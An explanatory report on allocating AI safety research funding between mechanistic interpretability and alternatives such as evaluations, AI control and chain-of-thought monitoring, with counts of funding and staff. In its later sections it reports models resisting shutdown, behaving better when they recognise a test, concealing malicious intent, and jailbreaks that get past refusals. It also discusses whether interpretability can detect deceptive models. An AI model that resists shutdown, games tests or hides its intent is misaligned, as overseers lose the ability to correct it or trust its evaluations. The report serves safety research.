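# Allocating AI safety research resources between mechanistic interpretability and other approaches

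## What mechanistic interpretability is and what it competes with for resources

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a neural network's behaviour in terms of its internal representations and computations. It is part of AI safety, the wider effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, and it competes for that effort's money, staff and computing power with approaches that don't look inside a model. The field is young. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in 2025 that the field had only recently grown to a couple of hundred people. Researchers and funders disagree about whether that is too many or too few.

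The field exists because engineers do not write the rules that a neural network follows. They choose a structure, feed it data and let an algorithm adjust billions of numbers until the outputs improve. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the result as grown rather than built, because its makers can read every number in it and still not know how it does a task. They count an explanation as mechanistic interpretability if it concerns the model itself, refers to things that exist in it, traces causes step by step and makes claims that an experiment could refute. The explanation's intermediate steps must match the network's intermediate results layer by layer, so an explanation that reproduces the model's outputs by a different route fails.

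### The tools

A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots such as Claude and Gemini, computes with parameters, which are numbers that stay fixed once training ends, and activations, which are intermediate results it computes afresh for each piece of text. Each layer produces a long list of activations, which researchers can read and overwrite. They use a technique called activation patching to find where a model stores a fact, such as that Michael Jordan played basketball. They ask the model for Jordan's sport and then for Babe Ruth's, copy one component's activations from the Jordan run into the Ruth run, and check whether the answer changes. If it does, that component probably carries the fact.

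A feature is a property that the network represents, such as "this word is a verb". Many neurons (a neuron is one entry in the list of activations) respond to several unrelated features, though early researchers hoped that each would represent only one. The usual explanation is superposition: the network represents far more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction, meaning a particular weighted mix of neurons, and letting the directions overlap slightly. With two neurons, for example, the features might lie along diagonal directions, so each neuron's activation would mix them. Andy Arditi, Nanda and colleagues found a clear example of a feature direction in chat models, where a single direction governs whether the model refuses a request.

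Circuits are groups of connected components that carry out a computation. Nanda found one in a small network that had learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. Without being taught the method, the network turned each number into sines and cosines and combined them with identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b. Circuits in language models are messier. In 2022 researchers traced how a model picks the right name to finish a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Their circuit included more than two dozen attention heads (components that move information between words) and left other parts of the network unexplained. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, writes in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that his team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao concedes that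 the comparison is somewhat unfair to the older work, because his team trains new models to be easy to interpret instead of explaining existing ones.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) look for features that nobody has named in advance. They are a form of dictionary learning, which *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a paper that Anthropic first published in 2024, describes as a standard method for explaining dense vectors as sparse combinations of unknown ones. Given a list of activations x, the SAE computes a much longer list of coefficients f, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds x as

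x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

where b is a constant offset and each d is a direction that the SAE has learned. Training pushes down the reconstruction error and the amount of activity in f together. A person, or another model, then reads the passages on which one coefficient is large and guesses what it stands for. In a tiny one-layer model Anthropic's researchers expected little and found three separate features for Base64, a way of encoding data as letters and digits.

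Sparsity is only a proxy for interpretability, so a sparse feature can still be hard to understand. Suppose a model represents both "starts with E" and "elephant". Both should be active on the word "elephant", but the SAE uses one active feature instead of two by folding "starts with E" into "elephant". The other feature then means "starts with E, unless the word is elephant". *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026), from Oxford, warns that not every SAE feature is interpretable or of practical use.

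Probes suit the opposite case, where the researcher knows what to look for. A probe is a small classifier, often a weighted sum of activations with a threshold, trained on labelled examples to detect one property. Nanda's team used probes to study jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into answering harmful requests. The models complied, but the probes still detected from their activations that the request was harmful. The jailbreak had stopped that representation from triggering a refusal. Probes take so little compute that a company could run one on every query. It is less clear how well they would work against people trying to evade them, since few have had the chance to try.

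Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding or subtracting a direction in its activations. Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude, strongly amplified it and briefly let the public talk to the modified model. The model mentioned the bridge in almost every answer, including a list of ingredients for spaghetti and meatballs.

### Ambitious and pragmatic interpretability

Ambitious interpretability aims at a near-complete understanding of a network. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) call its furthest goal "enumerative safety": a complete, human-understandable list of a model's features, and with it a guarantee that the model will not deceive or do other dangerous things. Gao gives more modest reasons for pursuing deep understanding. He compares it to a software debugger, which exposes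 wrong assumptions all at once, while outside tests give only a few clues each. He also expects such knowledge to remain useful after today's models are replaced. However, he reports that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures of understanding.

Pragmatic interpretability starts from a safety problem and accepts partial understanding. Nanda's team set out the approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in late 2025 after the team gave up full reverse-engineering as its main aim. Researchers pick a goal that matters for future AI, find a proxy task (a measurable stand-in on current models) and try the simplest methods first.

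The team's main example comes from Anthropic. In tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%, largely because the model had become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness, derived from a single pair of contrasting prompts, the measured rate rose to roughly 8%. They had only partly suppressed the awareness, and some of the change may have been a side effect of the steering, but the 0% figure was clearly unreliable.

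Nanda's team describes its programme as something broader than mechanistic interpretability, and some of its work doesn't use model internals at all. For example, Sen Rajamanoharan, a colleague of Nanda's, looked into why models sometimes blocked their own shutdown in a demonstration. He read their written reasoning, guessed that they had taken finishing the task as the overriding instruction, and reworded the prompt to say that allowing shutdown mattered more, after which the models stopped resisting. A funder can therefore end up paying for prompt experiments under "interpretability" and for steering under "evaluations".

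Much of the funding dispute concerns only the ambitious part of interpretability, which is full reverse-engineering. Nanda thinks too large a share of the field works on this, but he does not want the share to fall to zero, and he opposes deep cuts to interpretability as a whole.

### The alternatives

Evaluations measure what a model can do and how it behaves, including through red-teaming, where testers try to provoke bad behaviour. If they worked, a company or regulator would know that a model was dangerous before its release. Scalable oversight research looks for ways to supervise AI on work that people cannot easily check, for instance by having two systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. If it succeeded, people could train systems more capable than themselves without rewarding answers that merely look right.

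Training for better behaviour uses human ratings, written principles and better data to change what a model tends to do. If it succeeded, it would produce the most direct result, a model that behaves well even when nobody is watching. Robustness research tries to preserve that behaviour under jailbreaks, poisoned training data and unfamiliar conditions, so that safeguards that pass laboratory tests also work in deployment.

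AI control starts from the assumption that training may have failed. Its safeguards, such as restricted permissions, monitoring and human review, limit what a misaligned model could do. They would let a company get useful work out of a system it does not trust. Chain-of-thought monitoring means reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. It would give overseers early warning of a bad plan in ordinary language, but the written reasoning does not always show how the model reached its answer. Researchers have found models that answer yes when asked whether magnesium has a larger atomic number than aluminium, and yes again when the names are swapped, with a plausible argument each time. Nanda expected the method to stay valuable for perhaps one to three years from 2025. He thinks it is more promising for hard tasks than easy ones, because the model needs the written steps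 to solve hard tasks.

Theoretical work studies goals, learning and decision-making mathematically. At its best, it would give reasons, perhaps proofs, to expect a design to stay safe at untested levels of ability. Security protects model weights (the parameters) and the computers that hold them from theft and sabotage. It matters to every other approach because a thief can run a stolen model without its monitors and train away its refusals.

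These approaches compete for budgets, but they can be used together. Nanda suggests, for example, that a control scheme could screen all of a model's activity with a probe and send only the most suspicious 1% to a slower, more expensive monitor, which would cut the cost of monitoring about 100-fold.

### Who divides what

Foundations make grants and commission research plans. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) sets out the field's unsolved questions on behalf of one foundation, Schmidt Sciences. Its contributors came from companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, nonprofits, and universities including MIT, Harvard and Northeastern. Governments fund research and also employ researchers, such as Ayonrinde at the UK AI Security Institute. AI companies assign staff and computing power to their own safety teams. Private investors also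 fund interpretability work. Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, raised $50 million before it had a finished product.

Training programmes also influence allocation, though less visibly, by deciding which newcomers get a mentor and in what subject. In Nanda's account, MATS plays the largest role. It pairs people entering AI safety with established researchers, and Nanda alone takes on about eight every six months. One SAE paper, *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), acknowledges MATS for facilitating the work and a separate organisation, AI Safety Support, for funding two of its authors. Finally, individuals allocate only their own working years.

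Mechanistic interpretability competes with other safety approaches for money, people, computing power and access to models, and having more of one doesn't easily make up for a shortage of another. A foundation can pay for more junior researchers in a month, but experienced mentors take years to develop, and Nanda sees mentoring and hiring capacity as a limit on how fast any subfield can grow. Access to models is the hardest to buy. White-box methods need a model's parameters or activations, which companies seldom share for their best systems, so most outside researchers work on open models. Black-box methods use only inputs and outputs, so they can run on almost any model the public can query.

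### Why interpretability drew so many people

Nanda calls the field "an enormous nerd snipe", meaning a puzzle that clever people cannot leave alone. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say it appeals to researchers because neural networks remain mysterious even though researchers can measure everything in them exactly, repeat any experiment perfectly and intervene at any point, which no biologist can do with a brain.

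Mechanistic interpretability is also easy to enter. A beginner can work through the free ARENA coding tutorials, open a free online notebook and reproduce a published result without joining a laboratory. Nanda says newcomers with a mentor often produce work for top conferences within three or four months. Newer fields such as AI control have had fewer teaching materials and, in his view, worse marketing.

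Cunningham and colleagues trained their SAEs with orders of magnitude less computing power than it took to train the original models. But when Nanda's team built a public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2, an open Google model, the work took far more computing power than interpretability projects usually need and, as Nanda recalls, about 20 petabytes of storage.

None of these attractions depends on how much the work reduces risk. A low entry cost helps funders because a small grant goes further, but a large number of applicants may only be the result of good tutorials.

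### The order of the decision

Someone who must divide resources among these approaches first needs to know how much money and how many people each already has, with a rule for counting projects that fit two categories. They then need the arguments for and against interpretability, which describe the outcomes that would justify giving it a large or small share. Experiments comparing interpretability with simpler methods can test some of these claims and settle part of the disagreement. Expert surveys and published priority lists help with the questions that experiments can't answer.

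All this describes each approach as a whole, but the allocator controls only the next dollar or hire, so the next step is to estimate what that addition would achieve. The best individual additions may still make a poor set if they all rest on the same assumption, so the allocator has to check whether they could fail for the same reason before fixing the split. The allocator then has to turn the split into grants, posts and computing budgets, and agree in advance on the dates and results for moving resources if the first estimates prove wrong.

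## Counting the money and people each approach already has

There is no reliable breakdown of AI safety funding by research approach. Funders publish totals that mix technical research with security, training and sometimes policy. Several people have instead counted staff, papers or places in training programs. By their counts, interpretability makes up roughly 10% to 30% of technical safety work, depending mostly on how each person defines it.

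### Philanthropic money

Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Three different figures describe its AI giving in 2025. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports $157 million for technical AI safety across more than 200 grants, up from $46 million in 2024. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of its AI grantmaking reports $351 million for technical safety, security and field-building together. The public grants of the two Coefficient funds that cover AI and other global catastrophic risks total roughly $400 million.

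All three totals can be right, but they measure different things. If interpretability had received a hypothetical $40 million, its share would be 25% of the first total and 10% of the last. The $157 million is the right denominator for comparing interpretability with other technical approaches. It is still a little too narrow, because grants to training programmes may be classed as field-building and still fund the next group of interpretability researchers.

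Totals also go out of date quickly. In March 2026 Coefficient's chief executive warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year. By the later update, Coefficient was on track to commit over $1 billion to technical safety, security and field-building. It had committed $352 million in August alone, about as much as in all of 2025. Some of these commitments cover several years, so the amount committed in a year overstates the amount spent that year. For example, Coefficient committed more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, which works on AI control.

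The largest grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation under Geoffrey Irving that will do what Coefficient calls rigorous alignment research. The grant is larger than Coefficient's total funding for technical safety in 2025. Suppose a quarter of the 2025 money went to interpretability, Coefficient repeated every one of those grants, and Resolution did no interpretability. Adding the Resolution grant would cut interpretability's share from 25% to about 12% without reducing its funding. Because a share can fall when other approaches grow, an allocator should also look at absolute amounts.

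Public figures for the other philanthropic funders are rougher. In 2025 Longview Philanthropy, which mainly advises large donors, directed about $60 million to AI safety. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Jaan Tallinn finances, gave about $35 million, Macroscopic Ventures about $30 million and Schmidt Sciences about $10 million. The OpenAI Foundation gave nothing that year but might give around $250 million in 2026, and Longview might direct $350 million. Both 2026 figures are extrapolations from part of a year, and Longview's comes from doubling its growth in the first six months. The OpenAI Foundation's programme also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people, so a large share of its money may not go to technical safety research. Adding these amounts would count some dollars twice, because some of the funders give through one another.

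None of these totals is broken down by approach, so any percentage for interpretability's share of philanthropic money is currently a guess. Somebody could probably fill the most useful gap by reading Coefficient's 200-odd public grants for 2025 and sorting them by method.

### People, papers and training places

In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese (2025) estimated that about 600 full-time equivalents work on technical AI safety and another 500 on governance, advocacy and other non-technical work. He found organisations with the help of an AI search tool, visited their websites, estimated how many staff each had and put each in one category. The organisations in his interpretability category have 122 of the 620 technical staff, or 20%.

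Interpretability's share of staff depends heavily on the rule of one category per organisation. McAleese puts all 40 of Anthropic's safety staff under interpretability, though Anthropic also has an Alignment Science team. He puts all 30 at Google DeepMind under miscellaneous research, though Nanda's interpretability team is there. All 50 people at the UK AI Security Institute count as evaluations staff. Moving Anthropic out of interpretability would lower the share to 13%, while leaving it in and adding Google DeepMind would raise it to 25%. Neither extreme is right, but the range can't be narrowed using the table.

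It also misses people. A commenter who works on technical safety in academia objected that McAleese had really counted staff at AI safety organisations, and that many university researchers do safety work without the label. McAleese agreed that the number was a proxy. (He also listed one organisation, Apart Research, twice, with 10 staff and then with 40, but removing either entry barely changes the interpretability share.)

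*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), a project of Arb Research, divides the field by research agenda instead of by organisation. Its staff estimates are wide ranges, such as 5–50 people for AI control, 10–100 for chain-of-thought monitoring and 100–200 for reverse engineering of networks. The ranges for all the white-box agendas add up to roughly 380 to 930 people, far above McAleese's 122 or the couple of hundred that Nanda mentioned. Much of the gap is probably double counting, because people can appear under several agendas. The entries for "pragmatic interpretability" and "other interpretability", for example, have the same estimate of 30–60 people and begin with the same names.

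The reviewers also guess that more than 500 people at AI companies do "iterative alignment", which means adjusting models' behaviour during training. McAleese counts only 15 technical safety staff at OpenAI, so he must have left most such people out. Adding these 500 people to his table would lower interpretability's share from 20% to about 11%. People disagree about whether they should count as safety staff, since much of their work also makes a model more useful to customers.

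Papers are easier to count than people. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They searched company websites and a preprint server, read titles and abstracts, and assigned each paper to the single category that fitted best. Mechanistic interpretability had 19 papers, or 24%, second to work on improving human feedback with 39%. Robustness had 13%, safety evaluations had 11%, and AI control had none.

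Arthur Conmy, who works with Nanda on pragmatic interpretability, checked the part of the dataset he knew. In a comment on a post by Stein-Perlman (2024), *IAPS*, he wrote that the dataset missed about half of Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability output. Anthropic produced at least 12 of the 19 papers, so at most seven came from Google DeepMind, and by his estimate about as many were missing. Adding seven more would raise interpretability's share to about 30% if the other categories had no gaps, which is unlikely. Any count of published work is also biased towards interpretability because, as Delaney and colleagues point out, interpretability findings are fairly safe to publish, while a paper on defending models can help attackers.

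The 2024 figures are now two years old and no longer justify treating AI control as an empty field. For the year to the end of November 2025, the data tables of the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety list 22 papers and posts on control and 17 on chain-of-thought monitoring.

Places in training programs give an early sign of where new researchers will go. MATS's *Summer 2026* cohort, its largest so far, had 120 fellows and 100 mentors. Fellows join "streams", each led by a mentor or research group. MATS's *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* groups 34 of that summer's empirical streams by subject. Eight (24%) did interpretability, 11 tested for dangerous capabilities and 13 worked on control and oversight, with one stream counted twice. The analysis leaves out Nanda, who selects his fellows separately, and doesn't weight streams by size, so interpretability's share of fellows could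 be noticeably different.

In the same data, 604 people applied to at least one interpretability stream, and 6.8% of them made it onto a stream's ranked list. Control and oversight had 627 applicants, of whom 9.4% were ranked. Interpretability had about as many applicants as control but fewer mentors to take them, which fits Nanda's view that mentoring limits how fast a subfield can grow. Future track sizes will not show how the two compare, because MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* places interpretability in a broad Empirical track for winter 2027, with control, oversight, evaluations and robustness.

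### How the definition changes the share

Much of the agreement between McAleese's 20% and the 24% from both Delaney and colleagues and MATS is probably coincidence. McAleese's figure is a share of staff at safety organisations, Delaney and colleagues' is a share of company papers, and MATS's is a share of empirical mentoring streams. Each also depends on somebody's judgement about what counts as interpretability.

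With the Shallow Review's data, we can change that judgement while keeping the same projects. The reviewers went through a year of preprints and forum posts and spent about two hours on each agenda. The agendas contain 772 entries for papers and posts, excluding the separate lists for individual companies. Some works appear more than once, so the percentages below are shares of entries.

| What counts as interpretability | Entries | Share of 772 |
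|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering, sparse coding and causal abstractions | 80 | 10% |
| All white-box agendas except probing, steering and pragmatic work | 153 | 20% |
| All white-box agendas | 202 | 26% |
| All white-box agendas plus four related agendas from other sections | 218 | 28% |

The narrowest row is closest to ambitious interpretability. It has 33 entries on reverse engineering, 44 on sparse coding (the family that includes SAEs), and three on causal abstractions, where researchers check whether a network carries out a particular simple algorithm. Some SAE papers have practical aims, so even 10% may overstate the ambitious share.

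The second row adds work such as comparing a model before and after fine-tuning and studying how structure develops during training. It also adds 12 entries on data attribution, which traces a model's behaviour back to its training examples. Many people who do that work would not call themselves mechanistic interpretability researchers.

The step from 153 to 202 entries matters most for the funding dispute. It adds 15 entries on steering, 11 on detecting lies and deception, 11 on monitoring concepts inside a model, 9 on extracting what a model knows but does not state, and 3 under pragmatic interpretability itself. These 49 entries raise the share from 20% to 26%. Probes are common in the lie detection, monitoring and extraction groups, though the lie detectors include some black-box methods.

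The *Pragmatic interpretability* category in Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety (2025) has only three entries because most pragmatic work appears under the problem it addresses. One of the three is *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, which a different reviewer could reasonably have filed under evaluations. Conversely, the last row of the table adds 16 entries from outside the white-box section, including a small group on steering that the reviewers placed under black-box safety even though their own description mentions changing a model's internal representations.

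These figures are too rough to support fine distinctions. The reviewers call their work shallow and use only public information. A commenter from AE Studio, a company that does safety research, reported that three titles listed under the company's agenda did not exist. Three entries barely change a total of 772, but the mistake suggests that nobody checked every line. The gap between 10% and 26% is far too large for such errors to explain.

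Interpretability already has a quarter of the field, but that share includes probes, steering and lie detectors. Full reverse-engineering alone accounts for closer to a tenth. A critic who cites the quarter as a reason to stop funding reverse-engineering is therefore counting other work that they may well want more of. A supporter can make the same mistake by citing the usefulness of probes to request money for reverse-engineering.

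The practical remedy is to record each project's method and the problem it is meant to solve. A probe built to detect deception during deployment would have "model internals" in the method column and "monitoring" in the problem column. The allocator can then add up either column without choosing a single category for each project. A foundation with 50 active grants could do this in an afternoon, and two people who disagree about the word "interpretability" would still get the same totals.

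### Company teams and private investors

Much of the work on interpretability takes place inside AI companies, so philanthropic totals miss it. Anthropic, for example, produced at least 12 of the papers in the 2024 count. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists an interpretability team at Google DeepMind alongside safety teams for oversight, risk assessment and loss of control. No reliable public figure exists for what these companies spend on interpretability. Headcount would not give a reliable estimate, because it leaves out computing power, and training SAEs on a large model can use a great deal of it.

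Delaney and colleagues argue that outside funders should look at what companies already do, and are likely to do next, so they can fund different work instead of duplicating it. They think companies have some reasons to pay for interpretability, even though customers will hardly notice it. Impressive results help with hiring, better understanding may lead to more useful models, and some planned regulations would require companies to explain their systems' decisions. They do not include interpretability among the approaches that companies are likely to neglect, which are model organisms of misalignment (models that researchers deliberately make deceptive or otherwise flawed to study them), safety problems between several AI systems, and designs with built-in guarantees.

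Private investors have put large sums into interpretability as well. Goodfire, the start-up mentioned earlier, has raised $207 million in three rounds:

- $7 million in 2024, for engineers, researchers and the company's core technology, according to the announcement in 01net's *Goodfire Raises $7M to Break Open the Black Box of Generative AI*
- $50 million in April 2025, with Anthropic among the investors, as reported in SVDaily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025)
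- $150 million in February 2026, at a valuation of $1.25 billion, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026)

The total is more than Coefficient gave to all of technical AI safety in 2025. Interpretability may still need donations, though, because the investors are funding a company that also does commercial work. The 2025 round was meant to fund both research and Ember, a platform that lets customers inspect and adjust models, and Goodfire was already working with the Arc Institute to extract biological concepts from a DNA model. In Work-Bench's *Goodfire Raises $150M Series B to Advance the Frontier of AI Interpretability*, one of the investors says the newest money will go to research, the core product and partnerships in AI agents and the life sciences. Nobody has published how much of the $207 million pays for work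 on catastrophic risk.

Private money makes a further donated dollar less valuable only to the extent that it buys the same safety work. Suppose a foundation is considering a $1 million grant to test whether SAEs can find hidden goals in open models. If Goodfire would run that test anyway and publish the result, the grant buys a slightly earlier answer or a second opinion, which is worth something but much less than $1 million of new research. If Goodfire would instead spend its own money on its DNA model, the safety question stays open and the grant is worth about as much as it would be without Goodfire's funding.

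Most cases fall in between. A better way to train SAEs, developed for a paying customer, could help safety researchers if the company publishes it but does little for them otherwise. Before counting private money as a substitute, a funder should ask which experiments the company plans and whether outsiders will see the results.

A company's safety research may not substitute for independent work, even when the two look identical, if the company has an interest in the result. Delaney and colleagues argue that a company may prefer evaluations that its own model will pass, and that governments and philanthropists therefore have reason to pay for independent ones however much companies spend. The same reasoning applies to an interpretability method that a company uses to argue that its model is safe to release.

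Private investment can also make grant-funded research more expensive. Goodfire recruited researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and a nonprofit that wants the same people has to compete with start-up salaries and shares. A foundation's grant might then pay for fewer researchers than it would have a few years earlier, even though the safety question it addresses is just as neglected.

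## Weighing the arguments for and against mechanistic interpretability

Interpretability makes up between a tenth and a quarter of the field, depending on the definition. To judge whether that share is too large, an allocator needs a theory of impact, which is a stated chain of steps from a piece of research to less risk. "We will understand what the model is thinking" is incomplete as a theory of impact because it doesn't include how anyone would use that understanding.

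### How to test a theory of impact

An allocator can test a theory of impact by writing out its steps, finding the weakest one and asking whether another method would achieve the same goal with fewer resources.

If the research helps only when every step holds, the chance that it helps is the product of the chances of its steps. With three steps at 80% and one at 20%, that chance is about 10%. Raising one of the strong steps to 90% brings it to 11.5%, while raising the weak step to 30% brings it to about 15%. Visible progress on a strong step is therefore a poor reason to spend more on that step.

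In 2023, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who taught interpretability in AI safety courses, reviewed Nanda's list of 20 theories of impact for interpretability. He concluded that almost anything one might do with interpretability is probably easier to do without it. Segerie has since said that some of his claims no longer hold. It is still worth asking whether cheaper methods could achieve the same goals, because a method can work and still be a poor use of research funding.

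### Would interpretability detect a deceptive model?

A deceptive model behaves well when it expects people to be watching and pursues some other aim when it doesn't. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares testing such a model's behaviour to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. You might learn something from the answer, but you couldn't rely on it. Faking the computation behind an answer should be harder than faking the answer itself, so researchers hope to detect deception by examining that computation.

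For this to reduce risk, six things have to be true:

1. The deception leaves a trace in the model's activations at the time when researchers look.
2. Their tools pick up the trace.
3. They can tell it apart from innocent thoughts about deception, such as those of a model writing a spy novel.
4. The trace survives further training.
5. The result of the scan justifies a real change in confidence.
6. The company acts on it.

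An audit may find no trace of a plan to seize power because the model has not formed one. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, has pointed out that a factory cleaning robot has no plan for what to do in a jungle, and a model that has never had a chance to seize power may have no plan for what to do with one. It may only have learned that pleasing an overseer works well when there is one. Auditors can partly address this by staging such a chance, and a monitor that runs during deployment would be running when a real one arose.

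The tools also miss a lot. Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model, but Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. If so, Anthropic found about 3% of them at best. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Nanda describes models as a mixture of clean structure and a long tail of odd heuristics and half-learned special cases. He guesses that deception belongs to the clean structure, but he can't be sure.

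Recognising deception is harder than finding a feature with a suspicious label. Segerie gives the example of a feature that responds to guns, which might belong to a dangerous model or to one that is good at spotting dangerous guns. Researchers can learn more than the label tells them by suppressing the feature and checking whether the model's behaviour changes.

If a company trains a model until a lie detector that reads its activations stops firing, the model may learn to lie in a way the detector misses. However, a commenter on Nanda's post argued that a model's internals may still be more reliable evidence than its outputs, because companies work much harder on making models sound friendly than on how their activations look. That advantage lasts only while companies don't train against their detectors.

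Step 5 is the weakest part of the claim, at least if the aim is to certify a model as safe. Suppose 10% of the models a company audits are deceptive, and its scan catches half of these while raising a false alarm on 5% of the honest ones. An alarm then raises the chance that a model is deceptive from 10% to about 53%, but a clean scan lowers it only to about 5.5%. For a clean scan to lower it to 0.1%, the scan would have to catch about 99% of deceptive models, and nobody could establish such a catch rate without a large collection of models already known to be deceptive.

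Another commenter on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* suggested that researchers who understood 99.9% of a model could get round this by running only that part and leaving out the 0.1% where deception might hide. Someone replied that no existing explanation covers more than about 20–50% of the tiny part of a model that it addresses. Labelling a model's features may also fall short of understanding them, because an SAE's reconstruction depends on the exact size of each coefficient, and those sizes could carry information that the labels leave out.

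An alarm also might not determine what the company does. One researcher in the same discussion doubted that evidence from a model's internals alone would convince other people that the model was deceptive. Interpretability could still help by giving investigators leads that they can check by other means.

Other methods can do much of this with fewer resources. Besides chain-of-thought monitoring, Nanda suggests editing a model's written reasoning so that the model proceeds as if it had already ruled out being in a test. Testers could also ask many copies of the model the same question, without letting them coordinate, and look for inconsistencies in the answers. Nanda would probably prioritize chain-of-thought monitoring over interpretability for the first very powerful systems.

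That ranking depends on models continuing to reason in readable text. In 2023 Segerie put the chance of this at about 60% for the systems that matter, while Fabien Roger, who had formulated the hypothesis, put it at 20%. Hubinger was sceptical because a model need not write its deception down legibly, even if it writes down everything else. An allocator who agrees with Roger should value interpretability far more highly than one who agrees with Segerie, even if both accept every other step of the argument.

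Interpretability therefore looks useful for flagging possible problems, especially where a model's written reasoning is missing or suspect, but it doesn't look able to certify that a model is honest. Nanda reaches much the same view but doesn't conclude that funders should abandon the work. He doubts that any method will be highly reliable against systems far more intelligent than people, and he wants interpretability to be one imperfect safeguard among several.

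### Amodei's case for moving quickly

Amodei claims much more for interpretability. He argues that many of the risks of AI arise because nobody understands how the systems work. Companies can't rule out misaligned behaviour that they can't predict, and they find jailbreaks only by chance, one at a time. If they could see inside a model, they might be able to block whole classes of jailbreak and list what dangerous knowledge the model has. The long-run aim is an "MRI for AI", a scan with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, which developers would repeat after each attempted fix.

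In April 2025 he expected interpretability to reach this point within 5 to 10 years, so between 2030 and 2035, but he also thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. On those dates, interpretability would reach that point years too late. He replies that partial progress still helps, because each advance lets researchers diagnose more problems. He adds that governments could gain time through export controls on chips, which he thinks might give democracies a lead of a year or two and let them use some of it to work on safety.

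The first answer is reasonable but weakens the case for a very large share, since other approaches also offer partial progress, some of them sooner. The second concerns chip policy, which a research funder can't count on. Amodei also has a commercial interest, which he states openly. Anthropic wants to use interpretability to win customers in industries that need explanations for decisions. That doesn't make him wrong, but it means part of the work he calls for will have private backing.

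Nanda's objection is that people who argue this way hold black-box methods to a strict standard and interpretability to a lenient one. They point out, correctly, that a model can fake its behaviour, and then treat the gaps in interpretability as engineering problems that somebody will solve. (Nanda had first read Amodei as calling interpretability the only reliable path. He later corrected this, because the essay does not go that far.)

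Anthropic's nearer-term goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. As of October 2026, that deadline is a few months away if it means the start of 2027, or a little over a year away if it means the end.

### The 2026 results

The best recent evidence on that goal comes from Anthropic itself. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) introduces a tool for reading the concepts that a model is ready to put into words but may never say.

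They call it the Jacobian lens. Take the activations h at some middle layer ℓ and word position t, nudge them slightly, and measure how the model's final layer moves at that position and every later one. The matrix of these effects is a Jacobian. On any single prompt, it mixes the model's general readiness to mention a concept with whatever it happens to be doing with the concept there. The researchers therefore average over positions and a thousand prompts:

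J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for all t′ ≥ t

To read a new activation, they multiply it by J_ℓ and pass the result through the model's final step, which turns activations into a score for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring words are the ones this activation tends to make the model output, now or later.

Only a few of these directions are strongly active at once, and the researchers call the space of such sparse combinations the J-space. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, say it accounts for less than 10% of the variation in any layer's activations. They also describe an experiment that separates the J-space's role from routine processing. While Claude read a Spanish passage, the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its J-space. Claude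 then named the language as French and the country's old currency as the franc instead of the peseta, but when it only had to continue the passage, it kept writing in Spanish. Anthropic reports that when the researchers blocked the J-space altogether, Claude still held normal conversations but lost its higher-order abilities.

This bears on the first two steps of the deception claim. If a model needs the J-space for complicated reasoning, a complicated plan to deceive people may have to pass through it, where the lens can detect it. For example, Gurnee and colleagues found that the lens showed "secretly" and "trick" in a model trained to write malicious code. In safety tests, "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared, and removing those representations could bring out harmful tendencies that the model had concealed.

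The lens can detect only concepts that fit in a single vocabulary entry, its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and the researchers think it captures the underlying structure only approximately. A deceptive habit might never enter the J-space if it needs no deliberation, just as continuing a text in Spanish needs none. The clearest demonstrations of hidden intent come from two models with deliberately planted flaws, and two models are too few to estimate a detection rate. A company could use the lens today to look for problems, but it would need to know how often the lens misses them before claiming to "reliably detect most model problems".

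Nanda's part of the same external commentary includes an independent replication of some findings on an open-weight model, which gives some confidence that the results are not specific to Anthropic's systems or staff.

A second experiment gives reasons for both hope and worry about step 4. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in its J-space. Removing those representations largely undid the improvement, so they were causing at least some of it. The worry is that developers can now use training to change the same J-space that auditors read. A company that trained a model this way and also audited its J-space would need some other check on whether "honest" still meant what it did before the training.

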